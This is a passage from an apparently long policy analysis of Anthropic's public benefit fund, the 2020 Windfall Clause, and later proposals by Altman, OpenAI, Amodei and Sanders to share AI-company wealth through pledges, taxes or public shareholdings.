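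The next table shows what happens if the board always adds the full 2%, the fund keeps everything it receives, and Anthropic issues no other shares. It starts from a round total of 19 billion shares, including options and similar rights.

| Stage | Share price | Value of the company | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $83.00 | $1.6 trillion | 4.5% | $70 billion |
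| First milestone | $124.50 | $2.4 trillion | 6.3% | $153 billion |
| Second milestone | $186.75 | $3.7 trillion | 8.2% | $301 billion |
| Third milestone | $280.13 | $5.6 trillion | 10.0% | $563 billion |

At the third milestone, the original shares alone would be worth $237 billion. More than half of the fund's value would then depend on whether the board had chosen to add shares.

The board cannot take the first step before spring 2027. Trading began on November 19, 2026, and the 120th trading day falls on May 13, 2027. If the rule does not require a full 120 days of trading, the date could be a little earlier, since ninety consecutive closes above $124.50, starting on December 7, would end on April 16. On December 4 the shares were about $4 below that price.

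Anthropic could reach a milestone without extraordinary success. A share price that grows by 8% a year rises by half in a little over five years, and inflation alone would eventually produce the same rise. The rule as Token Runner quotes it has no deadline, whereas OpenAI's warrant depends on a tenfold rise over 15 years. If Anthropic's shares also rose tenfold, they would pass five milestones.

Anthropic compared the steps to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and said that it was "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. An executive whose contract promises shares at a certain price can sue for them once the price is reached, but the fund cannot. The board "may, in its discretion" issue "up to" 2%, so it could issue far less than that or nothing at all.

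The board would have little financial reason to refuse. After a 50% rise in the share price, issuing the full 2% would still leave the other shareholders with a gain of about 47%. The board is more likely to refuse if Anthropic needs its shares for something else, such as paying staff or financing data centres.

### Where the figure of 20% comes from

Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, of which only the 5% in the fund was new. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledge and a program in which Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

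Anthropic did not publish the split. The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the fully diluted total in June. If the overall figure of 20% is accurate, employees' pledges and the company's matching shares make up the remaining 7%.

The founders made their pledge when they started Anthropic in 2021. The company had no product, its shares were worth little, and the founders could not know that the shares would become so valuable. Their pledge is therefore closer to an ex ante commitment than the fund is. Fortune describes the pledge as covering 80% of their wealth, while Anthropic refers only to their equity in the company. The difference is probably small for people whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares.

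A personal pledge leaves the choice of causes to the person who made it, so seven people may end up directing more than $100 billion. This is close to the situation Larks warned about, in which rivals fear losing to a founder with a huge philanthropic account. Anthropic promised that none of the fund's shares would pay for lobbying or political giving, but the promise does not cover the founders' own donations.

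About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching scheme. This gives some support to O'Keefe's hope that AI companies' staff would favour corporate generosity, though unlike the Clause, the scheme relies on employees volunteering their own shares, which the company adds to. Matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out that shareholders bear this cost even though the company spends no cash on it.

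Little of this money will reach charities immediately. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in a May 2026 blog post that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount people intend to give. That is nearly 9% of what Americans gave to charity in 2018. Her estimate depends on share prices that have moved by billions of dollars in a week.

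### Why the fund is not a charity

Anthropic made the fund an LLC rather than a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of an American charity, to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". The company already does some work that serves both the public and its own business, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, and it keeps that work in-house. The fund is meant for larger or more unusual projects.

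There is a reasonable argument for using an LLC. An American charity can help people in need, but it would struggle to justify equal payments to a whole population, including the rich. An LLC can make such payments and also invest in businesses. That freedom could be valuable if AI quickly put large numbers of people out of work.

The freedom also removes several protections. An American private foundation must normally spend about 5% of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year, or roughly $3.5 billion for a holding worth $70 billion. It must also publish an annual return that lists its grants, and may not do most kinds of business with its insiders. Anthropic's fund has no minimum payout and could hold its shares for decades.

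Anthropic's reason for making the fund an LLC does not explain why Anthropic has to own it. The company could have given the shares to an independent LLC or trust with the same freedom to choose between grants, payments and investments. Ownership gives Anthropic control, and possibly time to decide on permanent arrangements. Until the board approves a governance structure, it will decide how to use the fund, and it may donate the shares to a third party or sell them.

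The board has some independence from investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Zinner reports that the founders control the election of the other three through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Investors therefore cannot easily elect a board that would abandon the fund. But the trust chooses directors to run an AI company, and they may not be skilled at giving money away.

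Pollard and Grantham-Philips noted that Anthropic had shared little about which organisations or issues the fund would support. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract". He recommended supporting existing effective nonprofits, and warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had taught them how to do philanthropy.

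Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's structure, governance and milestones in the coming months. Eight days later, it disclosed the milestones in the S-1. Securities law gave it a reason to be precise there about anything that might dilute investors, but no comparable rule requires it to tell the public who will benefit.

### Google's promise of 2004

Google made a similar promise at its own listing, when its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, said they expected to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. The offer price valued Google at about $23 billion, so 1% of the equity was worth about $230 million. Anthropic's contribution was five times as large as a percentage and about 300 times as large in dollars.

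Unlike Anthropic's promise, Google's also covered a share of each year's profits. Over a long period, that could matter more than the stock. One percent of Alphabet's current operating income would be about $1.6 billion a year, more than four times the $360 million it would owe under the 2020 schedule. A flat percentage raises more at this level of profit because it has no threshold.

A fund that holds only shares needs another source of cash. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that donations might come from selling shares or, later, from dividends. Anthropic's fund holds three-quarters as many shares as the company and its existing owners sold in the public offering, so selling them quickly could lower the share price.

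In 2006 Google put much of the money it had promised for philanthropy into Google.org, a for-profit division that could invest in companies and lobby as well as make grants. Anthropic has chosen a similar structure for similar reasons, but has ruled out lobbying.

### How the fund compares with the Windfall Clause

| Feature | Windfall Clause of 2020 | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before anyone knows which firm will win | After investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion |
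| Trigger | Annual profits above 0.1% of gross world product | None for the first 5%, then a 50% rise in the share price |
| Size | 1% to 50% of profits, depending on the bracket | 5% of shares, plus up to 2% at each milestone |
| Binding force | A contract that the distributor can enforce | The board decides on further shares and on payments |
| Recipient | A separate distributor | A subsidiary of Anthropic |
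| Reach | Humanity as a whole | No stated country or group |

The fund provides far more than the Clause would unless profits become enormous. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It would owe nothing under the Clause. Even if it had no costs, revenue at that rate would be $68 billion a year, about half of the $126 billion at which payments begin.

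A 5% stake entitles its holder to five cents of every dollar that the company pays out to shareholders. Leaving tax aside, the two schemes take an equal share of profits when:

0.009 + 0.2(*x* − 1) = 0.05*x*, which means *x* ≈ 1.27

Here *x* is annual profit as a percentage of gross world product. The Clause takes more than the fund only when a firm earns over about $1.6 trillion a year at 2026 values. If the fund's stake grew to 10%, that threshold would rise to $2.4 trillion. Above the threshold, the difference grows quickly.

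The fund combines two of the variants outlined in 2020, payment in shares and payments tied to market value. Managers would therefore find it harder to manipulate than a percentage of reported profits. However, Anthropic's milestones are fixed in dollars, so they do not adjust for growth in the world economy.

Anthropic made the promise late by the standard of the early proposals. The shares were already worth tens of billions of dollars, and Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, linked the announcement to increasingly negative public reactions to AI. But Anthropic was still far from windfall profits as the Clause defines them. It made the promise when it was already valuable but not yet reliably profitable, a stage that the 2020 report hardly considered because it focused on profits.

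Issuing shares immediately could have solved the worst enforcement problem, because an independent distributor that already held 5% of the company would not have to sue for it. Anthropic issued the shares but kept them in a subsidiary. A parent company can normally dissolve a wholly owned subsidiary and take back its assets, and the terms that Token Runner quotes do not prohibit this.

If Anthropic took the shares back, hardly anyone would have both the right and a reason to object. Delaware law lets larger shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors who fail to weigh its public purpose, and for a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough. But cancelling the fund's shares would make every other share more valuable, so most shareholders would gain from the broken promise. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue because nobody has named them. The main protections are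 the trust's power over the board and the risk to Anthropic's reputation, especially among employees who joined partly because of its mission.

The fund also depends on the success of one company. If Anthropic's own products put people out of work, its shares will probably be worth most when those people need help. But if a rival's products do, Anthropic may be losing customers to that rival, and the fund would shrink just as more people needed it. Selling some of the shares early and buying a mix of other investments would reduce this risk, but the fund would then gain less if Anthropic succeeds.

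Anthropic has not said whether the fund will spend mainly in the United States or worldwide. At the offer price, the fund could give everyone alive a single payment of about $8.50, or give $70,000 to each of a million workers who had lost their jobs.

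## From company pledges to taxes and public shareholdings, 2021–2026

Governments can require AI companies to share their profits instead of relying on voluntary pledges. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues considered two ways to do this, a tax on windfall profits and a public fund that owned shares in AI companies. They argued that a pledge could be better than either in some circumstances.

### The case for a pledge in 2020

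*The Windfall Clause* argued that governments were unlikely to agree to tax an AI windfall and share the proceeds worldwide, whereas companies could discuss a voluntary pledge immediately. If governments waited until one company had become enormously rich, that company could spend its money lobbying against the tax. A pledge, unlike a national tax, could also pay people in any country. Companies might also prefer donating to paying tax because donations earn them more goodwill.

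O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a decision by an elected government is often more legitimate than a private arrangement, and that a state has more power to make a company pay. They did not want the Clause to prevent a tax, and as a private contract it could not. To avoid charging a company twice, they suggested that an independent global body decide whether a new tax was good enough to replace the pledge. The body would accept a broadly legitimate global tax but not a badly designed national one.

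No company signed a pledge, so the argument that companies would accept one has held up worst. The argument about political feasibility also looks weaker now that American politicians with very different views have called for a public share of AI wealth. The argument about global reach has held up much better.

O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a public "Sovereign Automation Fund" that would buy shares in AI companies. Its members, possibly everyone in the world, would receive dividends and votes that they could not sell. Companies would get used to the fund before their profits became enormous, and the public would gain some control over AI, which the Clause did not offer. But the shares would be extremely expensive. A tenth of Alphabet would cost about $400 billion at its late October 2026 value. Boards can also use a "poison pill", a defence that commonly stops any one buyer from acquiring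 more than 10–15% of a company. A government could take the shares by law instead, but O'Keefe and colleagues expected intense opposition and a legal claim for compensation.

### Four later proposals

Later proposals mostly avoid the purchase price by taxing companies or having them issue new shares.

| Proposal | Who would pay, and how | When | Who would receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | Large companies in shares, landowners in dollars | Every year, at 2.5% of value | US citizens over 18 | Essay |
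| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Left open | Left open | Every citizen | Company policy paper |
| Amodei's tax (June 2026) | AI companies, or investors through capital gains tax | If AI causes widespread, lasting job losses | Everyone in a country that adopts it | Essay |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | AI companies, in new shares | 90 days after enactment, and whenever they issue more shares | People in the United States | Referred to a Senate committee |

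In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) estimated that his fund could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He started from $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in value, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax:

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 = $136 trillion

2.5% of $136 trillion = $3.4 trillion a year

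$3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Landowners would supply more than a third of the revenue from Altman's proposed tax, and much of the rest would come from companies that do not develop AI. Altman wanted to tax market value because companies can disguise their profits, defer them or move them abroad. At a value of $4 trillion, Alphabet would owe about $100 billion in shares each year, compared with the $360 million in cash it would owe under the 2020 windfall function. If a company issued no other shares, its original owners would hold only half of it after about 28 years of the tax.

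Altman also saw ways that companies might avoid the tax. They might move abroad, so he suggested a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. They might stay private, so private companies with revenue above $1 billion would build up a debt in shares until they listed. He thought a larger problem was that companies might pay cash out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. He proposed applying the full rate only once the economy had grown by 50%, and passing a constitutional amendment to stop voters from continually raising their own payments. He thanked O'Keefe, among others, for reviewing drafts.

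OpenAI's paper of April 2026 is much less definite. Its Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels noted that the paper does not specify how to "seed" the fund. It leaves that to policymakers and AI companies. OpenAI had once written a precise limit into its investors' contracts, but it did not say what it would contribute to the public fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June.

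According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets. The money would fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He also wanted incentives for employers to keep their staff.

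Amodei's basic income depends on future job losses, whereas the Clause depends on future profits. If AI put millions out of work but competition kept every company's profits ordinary, the basic income would still help, while the Clause would pay nothing. Of the two possible taxes, one on AI companies' profits would raise little in that case, while a capital gains tax would also reach owners of other businesses that had grown more valuable by replacing workers. Owners could postpone the capital gains tax, however, by not selling.

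### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would go much further, taxing companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares, so that a public fund owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, in the same mix of share classes. Every existing owner's percentage stake would halve, including the stakes of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

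The tax would cover data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. NVIDIA and the developers of leading models would therefore have to pay it. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public received shares only in the AI part.

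Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would run the fund. They would vote its shares and place representatives on company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could put these goals ahead of shareholders' financial interests without breaching their duties as directors.

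Sen. Bernie Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion in a press release, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion together. An annual payout of 5% would come to $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend this money and lets it choose between direct payments and services such as health care and housing, so nobody would have a right to $1,000.

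It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout may force the fund to sell its shares. For the fund's half of dividends to reach $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay their shareholders $700 billion in total. NVIDIA and Alphabet together have operating income of about $470 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Other companies would contribute, but many are spending heavily on data centres. The commissioners would probably have to sell shares or pay out much less than 5% at first.

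The rule for later share issues could matter even more to AI developers. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for nothing. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half owned by the fund, raises $100 billion from new investors:

| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 billion | $550 billion |
| Older private owners | $500 billion | $450 billion |
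| New investors | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Whole company | $1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The existing private owners lose $50 billion, so the rule works like a 50% tax on new capital. It would barely affect companies that could fund their growth from profits, but it would be very expensive for OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in early 2026.

The U.S. Senate records the bill as S. 4825, introduced on June 18, 2026. By August it had one sponsor and had only been referred to the Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under the Republicans. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

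### Trump's interest and a survey

President Trump also took up the idea of a public share. On June 10, 2026, he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that the public would then "become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). His remark "I think they'll do that" suggests a voluntary contribution. Altman had recently met Sanders to discuss public ownership.

Trump had already shown a liking for state shareholdings. In 2025 he ordered two departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and his government later took stakes in companies including Intel and US Steel (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund*, 2026).

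A voluntary scheme would probably be far smaller than the one Sanders wants. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) cites industry estimates of 1% to 5% of a company's shares, and says the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them. At OpenAI's April valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, paying out 5% of the holdings' value each year would give each American only about $100 annually.

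Public support for the larger transfer appears strong. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 American adults, conducted from June 18 to 29 and widely reported in July. Verasight asked about a proposed law that would make AI companies hand half their shares to a publicly owned fund, and randomly assigned people to a version of the question that named Sanders or one that did not.

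| Group | In favour, Sanders not named | In favour, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

The often-quoted 69% therefore comes from only part of the sample. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error for each would be about 4 percentage points (compared with 2.8 for the whole survey), so the overall difference of five points could be due to chance. Support among Democrats was 82% when the question did not name Sanders.

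Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists the question's wording among the reasons for caution. According to Verasight's summary, the question described a benefit to the public without mentioning any drawback. Many Americans own technology shares through pension funds, and respondents might answer differently if they first heard that the new shares would halve the value of those holdings. The survey is good evidence that the idea appeals across party lines, but weaker evidence that support would survive a campaign against it.

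### Objections to public ownership

Critics object that a state that owns half of an industry will regulate it less well. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sanders's aims, warns that public ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". Members of Congress voting on a strict safety law would know that if it reduced AI companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person.

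Sanders's bill would give the fund's commissioners goals other than profit, make them publish their votes every quarter, and bar them from owning shares in the companies. These rules would protect the commissioners' judgement better than that of Congress, which would both write the safety laws and distribute the money. Altman acknowledged a similar problem in 2021, when he wrote that the government would have to balance people's desire for higher share prices against the environment and human rights.

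Diversification would help more. Norway's oil fund spreads more than $2 trillion across thousands of companies around the world, most of which the Norwegian government does not regulate. If AI companies made up a tenth of an American fund's assets, the same safety law would reduce its value by about 1%. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would diversify, while the Sanders fund would start with only AI shares. However, the public would gain less from a diversified fund if a few AI companies captured most of the economy's profits, which was the possibility that originally prompted these proposals.

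Public shareholdings also carry a risk to public finances. Sovereign wealth funds normally invest a government's surplus revenue (Schena 2026), but the United States runs a deficit. Zuckerman reports warnings from economists on the left and right that an American fund would mean more debt. This is a strong objection to buying shares with borrowed money, but a weaker one to taking them as a tax. Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have invested no money to lose, but the fund would bear half of any fall, and people who had come to rely on its payments would get less. Alaska's fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

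A government might also feel obliged to rescue companies whose shares paid for its citizens' income. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money and would have more reason to than it does now.

Zuckerman also worries that a fund would protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A company that expects new rules to cost it 10% of its value would gain by giving away 5% to stop them. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues listed lower political risk as a benefit of signing the Clause, so they hoped to use the same motive that Zuckerman distrusts. The danger is greatest with voluntary gifts, because companies can negotiate over what they get in return. A compulsory transfer at a fixed rate leaves less to negotiate, though it still gives the state a reason to favour the companies it partly owns.

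Companies would certainly challenge the Sanders tax in court, most likely as a taking of private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that a government may collect taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case supports payment in shares but offers much weaker support for the amount. A court could accept shares as payment and still hold that taking half of a company, with seats on its board, is more than a tax.

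On fairness, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses from their own products can hardly complain about partial nationalisation. This is a fair reply to Amodei or Altman, but it does not address the objections of a pension fund that owns shares in a chip maker.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expected the bill to drive companies abroad and put American AI at a disadvantage. The bill would continue to tax a company that moved its legal home abroad if its management stayed in America or most of its shareholders remained the same. This rule would not stop investors from backing new companies elsewhere. An investor who would ordinarily want 10% of a start-up for a given sum would want about 20% if they expected it to hand half its shares to the government.

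### From humanity to one country's citizens

The early proposals were meant to benefit everyone in the world, but Altman's fund and the Sanders fund would pay Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. If the Sanders fund divided $350 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $42 a year, compared with more than $1,000 if it paid only Americans.

The reasoning behind the Sanders bill does not support limiting the benefits to Americans. Its findings describe AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity". The books, songs and computer code used to train AI came from many countries, and the companies earn revenue in many countries. Some foreigners would even lose money. Norway's oil fund owns shares in large American technology companies, so the tax would take half the value of its holdings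 in their AI businesses and give it to a fund for Americans.

The narrowing happened because Congress can compel American companies to pay but answers to American voters, and no government has both the power to tax these companies and a duty to the whole world. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, warning that countries without a winning AI company would have to find their own way to tax such a company's profits. Some could tax what the company sells within their borders, but a poor country with few paying customers would raise little.

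OpenAI's paper acknowledges the problem but doesn't solve it. The Decoder notes that the paper deals mostly with the United States but says that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Public ownership could be global in principle, since the Sovereign Automation Fund of 2020 might have given votes and dividends to everyone. A national fund could also set aside part of its income for other countries. If Congress gave away a tenth of $350 billion a year, that would be $35 billion, or a little over $4 for each person outside the United States. The money would be far more useful if it went to the poorest people or to the most effective health programmes.

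The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that shares its name with one of the distributors outlined in 2020, works towards a global safety net for people who lose their livelihoods to AI. An organisation like this could distribute money across borders, but a company or government would first have to provide the money, and none of the four proposals includes such a payment.

Countries can also share AI's benefits by giving others access to models or computing power. This may be easier to agree on than cash, because serving extra users costs a developer little and may win it future customers. A clinic or school could benefit long before any company earned a windfall. But the supplier could withdraw access during a political dispute, whereas a country that owned shares would keep its claim on the profits unless someone seized them.
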